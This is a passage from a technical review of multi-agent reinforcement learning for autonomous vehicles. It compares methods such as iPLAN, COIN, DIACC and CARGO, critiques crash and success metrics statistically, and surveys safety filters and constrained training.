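City traffic without human drivers provides a cleaner comparison. In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained vehicles in the MetaDrive simulator to cross an intersection without traffic lights, drive through a roundabout, and merge where four lanes narrow to one. The policy controls steering and throttle directly. The researchers trained each method with eight seeds and tested it on 160 drives. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that collided with another vehicle.

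| Method | Central critic | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | None | 18.0 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| CPPO | Plain | 24.4 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| ITD3 | None | 21.8 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| COIN | Models interactions | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

CPPO is IPPO with a central critic that receives information about all the vehicles. Adding the critic increased collisions in all three places, which agrees with iPLAN's results in chaotic traffic. At the roundabout, CPPO's vehicles collided almost twice as often as IPPO's, but more of them reached their destinations (71.6 per cent compared with 67.0 per cent), presumably because fewer got stuck.

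COIN and ITD3 build on TD3, an algorithm for continuous controls such as steering. In ITD3, each vehicle learns only from its own rewards. COIN gives each vehicle two critics, one to estimate its own future reward and a central one to estimate the average reward of all vehicles. The central critic includes a network that predicts how one vehicle affects another's next observation and reward, and a graph attention network that weighs these effects across the traffic.

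COIN also subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which estimates the average reward without taking the vehicle's own action into account. If the central critic predicts 5.2 with the vehicle's action and 5.0 without it, the vehicle gets credit for 0.2. Zhang and colleagues present this as a solution to the credit problem, but it should make little difference in their update rule. TD3 moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates, and subtracting a baseline that ignores the vehicle's action lowers the estimates of all its actions equally.

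The interaction networks matter far more. Without them, COIN's collision rate at the intersection rose from 3.9 to 22.7 per cent, about the same as ITD3's. At the roundabout it rose from 3.2 to 8.2 per cent, still below ITD3's 12.1. So a central critic can greatly reduce crashes, but giving it more information isn't enough if it can't identify which vehicles affect one another.

COIN's advantage may not carry over to iPLAN's highway, where most of the vehicles don't learn at all. COIN's vehicles all run the same policy, so if one learns to give way, they all do.

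Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, trained ten controlled vehicles among 15 simulated human drivers on a 1.3-kilometre road that loses a quarter of its lanes in some places and half in others. The simulated drivers use IDM to follow other cars and LC2013 to change lanes. In training, 60 per cent of them are normal, 20 per cent aggressive and 20 per cent cautious.

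Their method, DIACC, extends MAPPO with a central critic that relates the interactions between vehicles to the flow of traffic. It also replaces the equal sum of the vehicles' rewards with a weighted one, in which vehicle *i* has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

Lower rewards get higher weights, and the temperature τ controls by how much. τ falls from 2 to 0.05 over the first half of training. For two vehicles with rewards of −1 and −2, the worse-off vehicle has 62 per cent of the weight at the start and nearly all of it once τ reaches 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the vehicle with the lowest reward, although the others must still learn whether their own actions caused that low reward.

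The hardest test had 40 vehicles, eight of them controlled, on a road that lost half its lanes. Liu and colleagues counted safety-critical events, which include crashes, close approaches, short times to collision and emergency braking. The probability of such an event was 8.75 per cent with DIACC, 23.75 per cent with the same policy design and an ordinary MAPPO critic, and 19 per cent with human drivers only. DIACC was also faster, at 12.7 m/s compared with 10.8 for the ordinary critic and 8.4 for human drivers. With 30 vehicles, however, the probability with DIACC was 20 per cent, no better than with human drivers only.

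This is good evidence that a better central critic helps in mixed traffic. It is only weak evidence on whether centralised training works better than decentralised training, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a decentralised learner. A rule-based safety layer also corrects some of DIACC's dangerous actions.

### Sharing information on the road

IntNet's vehicles exchange messages both while learning and while driving, which greatly increased the share of drives in which every controlled vehicle arrived. Messages alone don't guarantee an improvement, however. Parada and colleagues tested two older methods that use them, and on the highway that share was 59.5 per cent with IC3Net, compared with 62.6 per cent without communication. At an intersection, it was 41.0 per cent with CommNet, compared with 65.3 per cent without communication.

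At the intersection, Parada and colleagues also varied the number of controlled vehicles. With four vehicles, 1.1 per cent of IntNet's drives and 2.2 per cent of IC3Net's included a collision. With ten, the figures were 5.2 and 15.4 per cent. IntNet had about the same success rate using 41 per cent of the possible communication links as it did using all of them.

IntNet's reward also deducts 5 for a collision, while iPLAN's deducts 1, so IntNet's results don't show that its training method would help iPLAN's vehicles.

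### A middle way

Zhou and colleagues used a local reward, averaged over a vehicle and its close neighbours. This is between an individual reward and a team reward.

Suppose a controlled vehicle cuts in front of another, which swerves and hits a third car. Individual rewards do not penalise the vehicle that cut in, so training gives it no incentive to stop doing so. A team reward penalises it, but also penalises controlled vehicles far down the road. The local reward penalises only the vehicles close enough to have played a part.

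On iPLAN's highway, a local reward would often be almost the same as an individual one. If the vehicles are randomly distributed, only about one of the 15 neighbours a controlled vehicle observes is also controlled.

Zhou and colleagues' vehicles also share one network's parameters. Each vehicle's experience improves the policy for all of them, so six vehicles provide six times as much practice per drive as one. They can still act differently because they observe different traffic. Sharing requires every vehicle to run the same software, which is normal within one manufacturer's fleet but unlikely among all the vehicles on a road.

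The evidence for the complete method is mixed, although Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. In light traffic, it had the highest average return, at 58.0 compared with 47.5 for a multi-agent deep Q-network, which learns action values instead of a policy. The Q-network had higher returns in medium traffic (51.6 to 44.7) and dense traffic (48.5 to 32.6), though its returns varied about three times as much. MAPPO trailed the local-reward method at all three densities. These figures are returns rather than crash rates, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test the effect of sharing parameters between vehicles.

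### Selfish vehicles with a common direction

Vehicles that learn separately may never settle on stable behavior. For example, one may learn to cut in, so another learns to close the gap. The first then learns to wait, the second stops closing the gap, and cutting in works again. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) look for rewards that rule out such cycles.

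In a Markov potential game, one function, called the potential, captures every player's incentive to change its policy. If one vehicle changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the vehicle's expected return changes by exactly as much as the potential:

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here *J*ᵢ is the expected return of vehicle *i*, π₋ᵢ is the other vehicles' policies, and Φ is the potential. When one vehicle changes its policy to raise its own return, Φ also rises, so a series of such changes can't lead back to where it started. If every vehicle keeps adjusting its policy this way, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no vehicle can raise its return by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium may still be unsafe, depending on the rewards.

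Yan and Liu argue that a driving task is a potential game if each vehicle's reward contains only terms that depend on its own driving, such as speed and comfort, and terms that are identical for both vehicles in a pair, such as a collision penalty. The potential is the sum of all the individual terms and each pair's shared term, counted once.

For example, braking might reduce a vehicle's speed reward by 0.2 but spare it and another vehicle a penalty of 1 each. The braking vehicle's own return would rise by 0.8, and so would the potential. A summed reward like the one used for QMIX and MAPPO would rise by 1.8, because it includes both vehicles' avoided penalties.

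However, the proof has a gap. It assumes that when one vehicle drives differently, the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same. But if a car brakes, the car behind it usually brakes too and loses some of its comfort reward. That loss lowers the potential without lowering the first car's return, so the two no longer change by the same amount. The vehicles in Yan and Liu's experiments can react like this, since they observe the distance and relative speed of the cars around them. The theorem is also limited to policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Training converged in their experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

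In those experiments, one vehicle has to merge from a ramp into a lane with four vehicles ahead of it and four behind. In the multi-agent version, all nine share a network that learns to maximise the potential. In the single-agent version, only the merging vehicle learns, with the same reward, and the rest follow IDM. Yan and Liu tested both policies from 500 random starting situations, with surrounding vehicles that used the learned policy, followed IDM or drove at a constant speed.

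The multi-agent policy never collided or failed to merge when the other vehicles followed the learned policy or IDM. It had lower collision rates and gentler acceleration than the single-agent policy. Yan and Liu suggest that the single-agent policy overfitted its training situations. The shared network may also have benefited from more varied practice, because it learned to make room as well as to merge. If so, the improvement would come from training many vehicles at once, whether or not the task is a potential game.

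Yan and Liu also tested the policy on merges that the US Federal Highway Administration had recorded on Interstate 80. The vehicle using the policy began each merge at the same position and speed as the human driver it replaced. In one example, it slowed down early to leave a large enough gap, while the human driver went for a smaller gap and had to brake abruptly. Yan and Liu report that the policy outperformed the human drivers on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort. However, the surrounding cars followed their recorded movements, so they couldn't respond to the vehicle using the policy, though they may have made room for the human driver.

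## What do survival time, success rate and speed say about a policy?

In chaotic traffic, iPLAN has both the longest survival time and the highest success rate of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested. The two measures are so closely related that these results count as only one advantage.

### One curve behind two scores

A graph of the share of vehicles still driving after each step starts at 100 per cent and drops with every crash. Its height at step 90 is the success rate, and the area under it is the mean survival time. Two policies with the same success rate can therefore differ in survival time only if their vehicles crash at different steps.

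The simplest assumption is that the crash hazard is constant, so that a vehicle still driving has the same probability *h* of crashing in every step. The success rate *S* and the mean survival time are then

$$S=(1-h)^{90},\qquad 1+(1-h)+\dots+(1-h)^{89}=\frac{1-S}{h}$$

We can calculate the hazard from the success rate alone, and the survival time from the hazard. Wu and colleagues don't report hazards or crash times. In the table for chaotic traffic below, the success rates and reported survival times are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from them.

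| Method | Success (%) | Hazard per step (%) | Predicted survival (steps) | Reported survival (steps) | Average step of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPLAN | 67.81 | 0.43 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 47 |
| IPPO | 42.50 | 0.95 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 50 |
| QMIX | 19.69 | 1.79 | 44.9 | 39.4 | 27 |
| MAPPO | 16.25 | 2.00 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 33 |

The predicted survival times for iPLAN and MAPPO are within two steps of the reported values. The main results cover six methods, including the two partial versions of iPLAN, in two kinds of traffic. In all 12 cases, the prediction is within seven steps of the reported survival time, although those times range from 39 to 76 steps. The higher success rate and longer survival time in iPLAN's abstract are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

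The gaps between predicted and reported survival give some information about when the crashes happened. On average, IPPO's crashes came later than they would with a constant hazard (step 50 instead of 39), and QMIX's came earlier (step 27 instead of 34). With 184 crashes for IPPO and 257 for QMIX, chance alone would rarely move these averages by more than about four steps.

If the hazard has one value in the first 45 steps and another in the last 45, IPPO's must rise from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent per step and QMIX's must fall from 2.4 to 1.2 per cent to match the published figures. A QMIX vehicle still driving after 45 steps would then be slightly safer than an IPPO vehicle at the same point.

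QMIX's vehicles may crash early because, as noted above, fast drivers mostly pass a controlled vehicle near the start of the drive. Some QMIX vehicles may also be more reckless than others, in which case the reckless ones crash first and leave a safer group behind. The confidence interval for QMIX's average speed is nine times as wide as MAPPO's, which suggests that its vehicles vary a lot. IPPO's late crashes are harder to explain, but its vehicles may learn to take more risks near the end of the drive, when they have less future reward to lose.

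At twice the normal traffic density, the iPLAN vehicles that crashed did so at step 22 on average, compared with step 47 at the normal density. The simulator places vehicles at random, so more of them probably start in dangerous positions when the road is crowded. If so, part of the crash rate reflects the starting positions and not the policy. Counting the crashes in the first ten steps separately would show how large that part is.

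Two policies can also have the same success rate but different survival times. In mild traffic, the version of iPLAN with only the manoeuvre estimate had the same success rate as the full iPLAN. Its survival time was five steps longer only because its crashes came at about step 44 instead of step 28.

Survival time is also a poor measure for comparing safe policies, because it can't exceed 90 steps. Cutting the hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent per step raises the mean survival time only from 86.1 to 89.6 steps. Even between iPLAN and MAPPO, survival time understates the difference. MAPPO's hazard was 4.6 times iPLAN's, but iPLAN's vehicles survived only 1.8 times as long.

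### What counts as a success?

iPLAN measures success per vehicle, and 67.8 per cent of vehicles finished without a crash. If the five vehicles on a road crashed independently, all five would finish without a crash in about 14 per cent of drives (0.678⁵). For IPPO, the figure would be 1.4 per cent.

Crashes probably aren't quite independent, because two controlled vehicles can hit each other and some drives start in worse traffic than others. The published margin for iPLAN's success rate is 5.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.1 points that independent crashes would produce. This suggests that crashes cluster in certain drives, leaving perhaps 20 per cent of drives without a crash instead of the 14 per cent expected if crashes were independent. Wu and colleagues' pictures of example iPLAN drives show all five vehicles unharmed, but an average of 1.6 of the five crashed in their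 tests.

The rule for ending a drive matters too. On iPLAN's highway, a crash ends the drive only for the vehicle that crashed. In highway-env's standard intersection task, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* shows, the drive ends for everyone as soon as any controlled vehicle crashes. With that rule and the same driving, iPLAN's drives would last about 40 steps on average, and about 83 per cent of its vehicles would end the drive unharmed. The score would rise by 15 points because the simulator stopped before the other vehicles had time to crash. (This calculation assumes independent crashes that each involve one controlled vehicle.)

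The success rate also depends on the length of the drive, so it means very little without a stated duration. At a hazard of 0.43 per cent per step, the success rate falls from 84 per cent over 40 steps to 68 per cent over 90 steps and 46 per cent over 180 steps.

Converting success rates into hazards puts different studies on a common scale. Parada and colleagues score whole 40-step drives, not individual vehicles. If every failure was a crash and crashes were independent, IntNet's highway success rate of 97.1 per cent corresponds to a hazard of 0.018 per cent per vehicle per step. Even without communication, their vehicles have a hazard of 0.29 per cent, which is below iPLAN's 0.43 per cent. The conversion does not correct for differences in traffic, which is much lighter on IntNet's highway.

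When Parada and colleagues increase the number of vehicles at their intersection from four to ten, the share of IntNet's drives with a collision rises nearly fivefold. Part of this increase is inevitable, since ten vehicles have more chances to crash than four. Each vehicle's risk roughly doubles, from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Even the doubling is uncertain, because with 100 test drives, only about one drive had a collision with four vehicles and five did with ten.

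Some studies also require the vehicles to complete a manoeuvre. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) tests vehicles that merge from a ramp onto a 520-metre road in a modified highway-env. About half the vehicles are controlled, and the rest follow IDM and a lane-change model. A drive succeeds if no vehicle crashes and every ramp vehicle merges. The crash rate is the share of drives with any collision. Many drives end with neither success nor a collision, and the last column gives this remainder.

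| Method and traffic | Merged without a crash (%) | Crash (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, light | 78.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| MAPPO, medium | 48.3 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| MAPPO, dense | 12.3 | 11.0 | 76.7 |
| Model predictive control, dense | 18.7 | 45.0 | 36.3 |
| CARGO, dense | 31.0 | 4.7 | 64.3 |

As traffic gets denser, MAPPO's success rate falls from 79 to 12 per cent because more vehicles fail to merge, while its crash rate hardly changes. Under a definition of success like iPLAN's, which requires only that nobody crash, MAPPO would succeed in 89 per cent of the dense drives.

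Judging a policy requires both its success rate and its crash rate. In dense traffic, model predictive control has a higher success rate than MAPPO but crashes four times as often. A vehicle that waited on the ramp could avoid every crash but never merge. CARGO, which trains vehicles to reduce the risks they are responsible for, has a higher success rate and a lower crash rate than either method, but it still fails to complete the merge in most dense drives.

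iPLAN's success rate has no such requirement to get anywhere. A vehicle that stood still for 90 steps and was lucky enough not to be hit would count as a success, so the score has to be read together with speed or distance.

### When the test contains hardly any crashes

iPLAN's tests contain plenty of crashes: 103 of its 320 vehicles crashed in chaotic traffic. Better policies are harder to measure. If a policy crashes in a share *p* of drives, the probability of seeing no crash in *n* independent drives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a crash rate of 3 per cent, the probability of 100 clean drives is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score in 100 drives is therefore still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

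If a policy completes *n* drives without a crash, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its crash rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Yan and Liu tested their merging policy 500 times without a collision, so it could still crash in up to about 0.6 per cent of such merges. Getting the limit below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 drives without a crash.

Published error margins can hide this uncertainty. For two vehicles at the intersection, Parada and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.0 ± 0.12 per cent for IntNet, and they describe testing it on 100 drives. With no collisions in 100 drives, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Even if each of the three training runs was tested on a separate 100 drives, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent, so the ± 0.12 doesn't measure the uncertainty about it.

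Comparisons are also less reliable when there are few crashes. Teng and colleagues report that CARGO reduces the crash rate in light traffic by 14.16 per cent relative to the best baseline. The rates are 2.00 and 2.33 per cent, each from 300 drives, so CARGO crashed in six drives and the baseline in seven. One more crash by CARGO would have erased the improvement. The comparison in dense traffic is far more convincing, because CARGO crashed in 14 drives and the baseline in 32.

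An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a crash rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent requires about 2,300 test drives per policy. A simple simulator can run that many easily, but more drives only make the crash rate estimates more precise for the policies already trained. Another training run may produce a safer or more dangerous policy, and measuring how much the runs vary requires more training.

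### How far does a vehicle get per crash?

Distance per crash combines speed and safety in one number. It can be estimated as the average speed times the mean survival time, divided by the share of vehicles that crash. In chaotic traffic, an iPLAN vehicle averages 21.61 m/s and survives for a mean of 76.2 steps. If a step lasts one second, the vehicle covers about 1,650 metres. Since 32.2 per cent of vehicles crash, there is one crash for every 5.1 kilometres.

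| Method | Speed, mild (m/s) | Distance per crash, mild (km) | Speed, chaotic (m/s) | Distance per crash, chaotic (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPLAN | 22.91 | 5.1 | 21.61 | 5.1 |
| IPPO | 22.63 | 2.9 | 22.28 | 2.6 |
| QMIX | 21.24 | 5.0 | 27.06 | 1.3 |
| MAPPO | 27.85 | 2.0 | 29.46 | 1.5 |

The distances, calculated from Wu and colleagues' published averages, are approximate because fast vehicles may crash sooner than slow ones within the same method, and a collision between two controlled vehicles counts twice. They also depend on the Farama Foundation's default of one decision per second. If the vehicles made five decisions per second, every distance would be a fifth as long. The ratios between methods would stay the same, so vehicles trained with iPLAN would still drive about 3.4 times as far per crash as those trained with MAPPO.

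Even the best figure, one crash per 5.1 kilometres, would mean about four crashes a day for a commuter who drives ten kilometres each way. The 67.8 per cent success rate sounds much better, mainly because each test drive is so short.

Unlike success rate, distance per crash doesn't depend directly on the length of the drive, and a vehicle can't improve it by standing still. A parked vehicle covers no distance, so its distance per crash is zero if anything hits it. The measure also accounts for the longer time a slow vehicle spends on the road for the same journey. MAPPO's hazard is 4.6 times iPLAN's per step but only 3.4 times per kilometre, because its vehicles drive faster.

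However, the measure gives all crashes equal weight, as does the success rate. A light touch in slow traffic counts the same as an impact at a closing speed of 16 m/s.

### Does safety have to cost speed?

Lower speeds generally go with fewer crashes on iPLAN's highway, but crash rates also differ greatly among the slow methods. In chaotic traffic, iPLAN's vehicles drive 0.67 m/s slower than IPPO's, and their success rate is 25 percentage points higher. Over ten kilometres, an iPLAN vehicle would take 14 seconds longer than an IPPO vehicle and, at the rates above, would average 2.0 crashes instead of 3.9.

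In mild traffic, iPLAN's vehicles are slightly faster than IPPO's and much safer, so choosing between the two doesn't require weighing speed against safety. iPLAN's vehicles also do better than QMIX's, driving 1.7 m/s faster with an almost identical success rate.

Teng and colleagues' merging tests support the same conclusion. In dense traffic, CARGO had the highest average speed of the eight methods, at 22.0 m/s, and the lowest crash rate, at 4.7 per cent. The slowest of the eight averaged 17.1 m/s and crashed in a third of its drives. A version of CARGO that spread responsibility for risk equally over all the vehicles slowed to 13.9 m/s but did not crash less often than the full version, with a crash rate of 6.7 per cent. This makes sense because a vehicle that merges well below the speed of the traffic forces the drivers behind it to brake. Driving slowly can therefore create danger on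 a ramp, even though it reduces danger elsewhere.

While a policy still drives badly, its speed and safety can improve together. For example, a policy that makes pointless lane changes can stop making them and crash less without slowing down. Once those mistakes are gone, slowing down may be the only way to reduce crashes further. Engineers use the term "frontier" for the best available compromises, which here means the lowest crash rate a method can reach at each speed.

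Wu and colleagues report one pair of values, speed and distance per crash, for each method in each traffic mix. In chaotic traffic, MAPPO's vehicles drive faster than QMIX's and travel farther per crash, so MAPPO is better on both measures. The results don't show whether iPLAN or MAPPO is the better method, because iPLAN is safer and MAPPO is faster. MAPPO might be as safe as iPLAN if its vehicles drove at 22 m/s, or iPLAN might crash as often as MAPPO if its vehicles drove at 29 m/s.

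A researcher could compare the methods by training each one several times with different weights on speed, then plotting crashes per kilometre against speed. This is easy in highway-env because its reward is normalised, so a larger collision penalty mostly reduces the value of speed. If one method has fewer crashes per kilometre at every speed, it is better, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on how fast the vehicles need to go. A simpler test would be to train all the methods with the same cap on target speed, although a method might learn well under one cap and badly under another.

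The comparison should also include a vehicle that doesn't learn and keeps its lane at 21.6 m/s, braking when necessary. Such a vehicle could do rather well, because the drivers behind it mostly brake or overtake. All of Wu and colleagues' baselines are learning methods, so we don't know how much of iPLAN's success comes from learning to predict traffic and how much any slow, steady vehicle would achieve.

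In the supplementary test that added iPLAN's two estimates to QMIX, plain QMIX drove at 23.50 m/s and QMIX with the estimates drove at 23.88 m/s. Slower driving therefore doesn't explain the higher success rate with the estimates, but each version was trained only once, so the evidence is weak.

Plain QMIX's results also show why methods need to be compared at matching speeds. Its success rate was nearly twice as high in this test as in the main results, but its vehicles drove 3.6 m/s slower. A researcher who had only one of these results could easily mistake a difference in speed for a difference in method quality.

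### Vehicles that drop out of the average

A crash can also distort the scores of the vehicles that are left. In *Safety Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning Enabled, Traffic Flow Optimization In 3D City-Wide Simulation*, Nuthakki (2025) trained a controller that sets green-light times and speed limits, but doesn't drive the vehicles, in a simulated city with 46 traffic lights and 879 vehicles. Crashes are deliberately frequent in the simulation because rare ones would take too long to study. A collision counts as serious if it holds a vehicle up for more than 30 seconds, and after 60 seconds the simulator removes the vehicle, as a tow truck would.

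The learned controller reduced serious collisions from 424 to 106 per test, but the city's traffic got much worse by one measure. The average time a vehicle spent standing still more than doubled, from 2.18 to 4.59 minutes.

Nuthakki attributes the increase to the vehicles that disappeared from the baseline after crashing. A vehicle that crashes early accumulates little stopped time because it no longer waits at red lights, and it leaves more room for the other vehicles. The safer controller kept more vehicles on the road, where they obstructed one another.

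Stopped time per kilometre, however, fell from about 6.4 minutes in the baseline to 3.0 with the learned controller, because the average vehicle covered 1,509 metres instead of 339. This correction is rough, because the baseline's stopped time includes waiting after collisions, while its surviving vehicles drove on emptier roads. Comparing the two cities over the first minute, before the simulator had removed any vehicles, would be a cleaner test of Nuthakki's explanation.

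This is survivorship bias, where an average can look good because the bad cases have dropped out. Teng and colleagues' merging time is open to the same problem, since they measure it only in successful drives, which leaves out every vehicle that never found a gap. From medium to dense traffic, MAPPO's average merging time rises from 11.9 to 13.0 seconds, while its success rate falls from 48 to 12 per cent. The average for dense traffic comes from 37 of 300 drives, presumably the easier ones.

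The speeds on iPLAN's highway have this bias too, because Wu and colleagues average each vehicle's speed only over the time before it crashes. In chaotic traffic, MAPPO's vehicles have an average speed of 29.46 m/s but last only 42 of the 90 steps on average. If a crashed vehicle counts as stationary for the remaining steps, the average speeds become 18.3 m/s for iPLAN, 16.6 m/s for IPPO, 13.9 m/s for MAPPO and 11.8 m/s for QMIX. iPLAN's vehicles therefore travel the farthest, although their published speed is the lowest.

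## Can rules and constraints prevent the crashes that penalties do not?

Vehicles trained with iPLAN travel farther per crash than those trained with the other methods, but they still crash about once every five kilometres. On that highway, a crash affects the policy only through the reward. An engineer can also check each action before the vehicle takes it, constrain training to keep danger below a set limit, or calculate controls that keep the vehicle within a set of safe situations.

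### Checking actions before the vehicle takes them

Chen and colleagues gave their merging vehicles two filters. The simpler one is action masking. The policy network gives each of the five actions a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of an invalid action with −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero. An action is invalid if it would take the vehicle into a lane that doesn't exist, above the maximum speed, or below the minimum. Masking avoids wasted practice, but neither rule involves other vehicles, so it can't stop a vehicle from merging into the car beside it.

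The second filter, a safety supervisor, deals with the other vehicles. Six controlled vehicles have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of actions, too many to check five times a second. The supervisor therefore checks one vehicle at a time, starting with the most urgent case. It ranks the vehicles by

$$p_i=p_m+p_d+p_h$$

Here *p*ₘ is 0.5 for a vehicle in the merge lane and 0 for any other, and *p*_d is the fraction of the merge lane the vehicle has travelled. The last term, *p*ₕ, is the negative logarithm of the vehicle's time gap divided by 1.2 seconds, so it grows as the gap shrinks. A tiny random number breaks ties. A vehicle that has travelled 80 of the merge lane's 100 metres and has a time gap of 1.2 seconds scores 1.3. A vehicle on the main road with half that time gap scores about 0.7, so it is checked after the merging vehicle.

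For each vehicle in turn, the supervisor predicts several steps of movement for the vehicle and its neighbours. It uses the approved actions of controlled vehicles it has already checked and repeats the last action of those it has not. It predicts the movement of human drivers with IDM and MOBIL. If two predicted paths come too close, the supervisor replaces the vehicle's action with the one that keeps the largest minimum distance to other vehicles. The policy then trains on the replacement.

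The table gives the results for the densest traffic, with four to six controlled vehicles and three to five human drivers.

| Steps predicted | Seconds predicted | Collision rate (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 16 | 21.71 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 14 | 22.52 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 22.56 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 22.73 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3 | 22.52 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 5 | 21.83 |

A supervisor that predicts only 0.6 seconds ahead often detects a conflict too late for any action to prevent it. Chen and colleagues attribute the crashes at longer horizons to prediction errors, which grow the further ahead the supervisor predicts. Chance may also contribute, since each row seems to be based on about 90 drives. Even with no collisions in 90 drives, the true collision rate could be about 3 per cent.

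The supervised vehicles were also slightly faster. The supervisor prevents many early crashes during training, so the vehicles get more practice per episode.

This test was close to a best case for the supervisor, which predicted the human drivers' behaviour with the same formulas that controlled them, apart from 5 per cent random noise. The supervisor also needs a roadside station that observes the human drivers and exchanges messages with every controlled vehicle.

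Chen and colleagues' method lost its perfect record when Teng and colleagues retested it as a baseline for CARGO, on a merging road with the same dimensions and similar numbers of vehicles. It crashed in 2.3 per cent of drives in light traffic, 8.0 per cent in medium traffic and 10.7 per cent in dense traffic. Harder traffic doesn't obviously explain this, because MAPPO's crash rate in dense traffic was 11 per cent in the retest, compared with 34 per cent in the original study. One difference is that vehicles started at 25 to 27 m/s in the original study and at 20 to 30 m/s in the retest. Two neighbouring vehicles could therefore start with a closing speed of 10 m/s instead of 2 m/s, which leaves a filter less time to act.

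### How much of the safety is learned?

A filter makes it hard to judge how safe the underlying policy is on its own. Chen and colleagues tested different collision penalties in medium traffic and found a collision rate of 10 per cent with a penalty of 10, and zero with penalties of 100 or more. Their filter, a safety supervisor, seems to have been on throughout, because the average speed at their standard penalty of 200 is 24.08 m/s, exactly the speed they report with the supervisor and well above the 20.30 m/s without it. If so, the supervisor couldn't make the policy trained with a penalty of 10 safe. It can choose only among the actions still available, and a reckless policy gets into situations where all of them are bad.

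Mu and colleagues leave less for their platooning policy to learn. The policy decides once per second whether to change lanes, while conventional controllers handle speed and steering. Every lane change must pass two safety checks. The time to collision with vehicles in the target lane must exceed 2.5 seconds, and an arbiter must confirm that no other controlled vehicle is moving into the same gap. The arbiter works from the front of the traffic to the back, and once it reserves a gap for one vehicle, any other vehicle trying to enter that gap must wait for the next decision. A further filter cancels lane changes that would neither help form a platoon nor gain the vehicle enough speed or space to be worthwhile.

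The vehicles had no collisions in 100 test drives at each share of controlled vehicles. Vehicles that used MOBIL to change lanes, without these extra checks, collided in up to 2 per cent of drives. A difference of two crashes in 100 drives could easily be due to chance.

Mu and colleagues write that the two safety checks guarantee safe overtaking independently of the reward. If they are right, the absence of collisions is evidence that the checks work, but little evidence of how safe the policy is. Two other learned policies also had no collisions with the same checks. A direct test would be to apply the checks to a policy that requests lane changes at random and count the crashes. Mu and colleagues varied the weights in their reward but kept the safety term fixed.

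The preferred speeds in their traffic also differ little. Human drivers want to travel at between 18 and 22 m/s, so two vehicles at their preferred speeds close at no more than 4 m/s, and a TTC of 2.5 seconds corresponds to a gap of at most 10 metres. The TTC check alone would even let a vehicle move in two metres ahead of another at the same speed.

### Keeping enough distance for an emergency stop

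A filter can also prepare for the hardest braking a driver might do, without trying to predict what the driver will do. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, take this approach with a single learning vehicle in the CARLA simulator. They call a gap safe if the vehicle could still stop in time after the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. In its simplest form, the required distance is

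$$d=v\,\delta t+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

where *v* and *v*ₗ are the speeds of the vehicle and the car ahead, *b* and *bₗ* are their hardest braking, and δ*t* is the reaction time. If both travel at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², a reaction time of one second requires 25 metres. If the following vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s², the distance rises to 38 metres.

The vehicle checks the gaps in front and behind, in its own lane and in the next one. A table then lists the actions it is allowed to take. For example, if the gap ahead is too short, the vehicle is allowed to slow down, or to change lanes if both gaps in the next lane are long enough. If the car behind is too close, the vehicle is not allowed to slow down.

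Up to 11 neural networks share the decision. The first chooses among all four actions (faster, slower, idle and lane change). If the table excludes its choice, a second network, which never had that action, chooses among the other three. If necessary, a third network chooses between the remaining two. This keeps a learned policy in control even after the filter intervenes. Yan and colleagues want to avoid the abrupt transitions that can occur when a rule-based controller takes over.

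The table has a weakness when the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is blocked. The only action it then permits is "idle", which keeps the current speed. The vehicle would keep driving towards a braking car because another car is following too closely. No action satisfies the distance rule here, but gentle braking would usually be better, since the driver behind can brake too.

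The rule also depends on accurate information. The simulator provides the exact position and speed of every car, and the formula requires each car's maximum braking rate. A driver who brakes harder than the formula allows for, or cuts in from the next lane, can make the gap too short before the vehicle can respond.

### Putting a limit on danger

Filters act while the vehicle is driving, whereas constrained reinforcement learning changes what training looks for. It separates the reward, which measures progress, from a cost, which measures danger. Teng and colleagues state the problem as

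$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma_r^{\,t}\sum_i r_i^t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma_c^{\,t}c_i^t\right]\le d_i\;\text{ for every vehicle } i$$

where *r* is the reward, *c* the cost, and *d* the highest expected cost a vehicle may have. The two discount factors can differ. The designer chooses a limit directly and doesn't have to guess which penalty would produce it.

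The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight λ, and adjusts the weight during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\right\}$$

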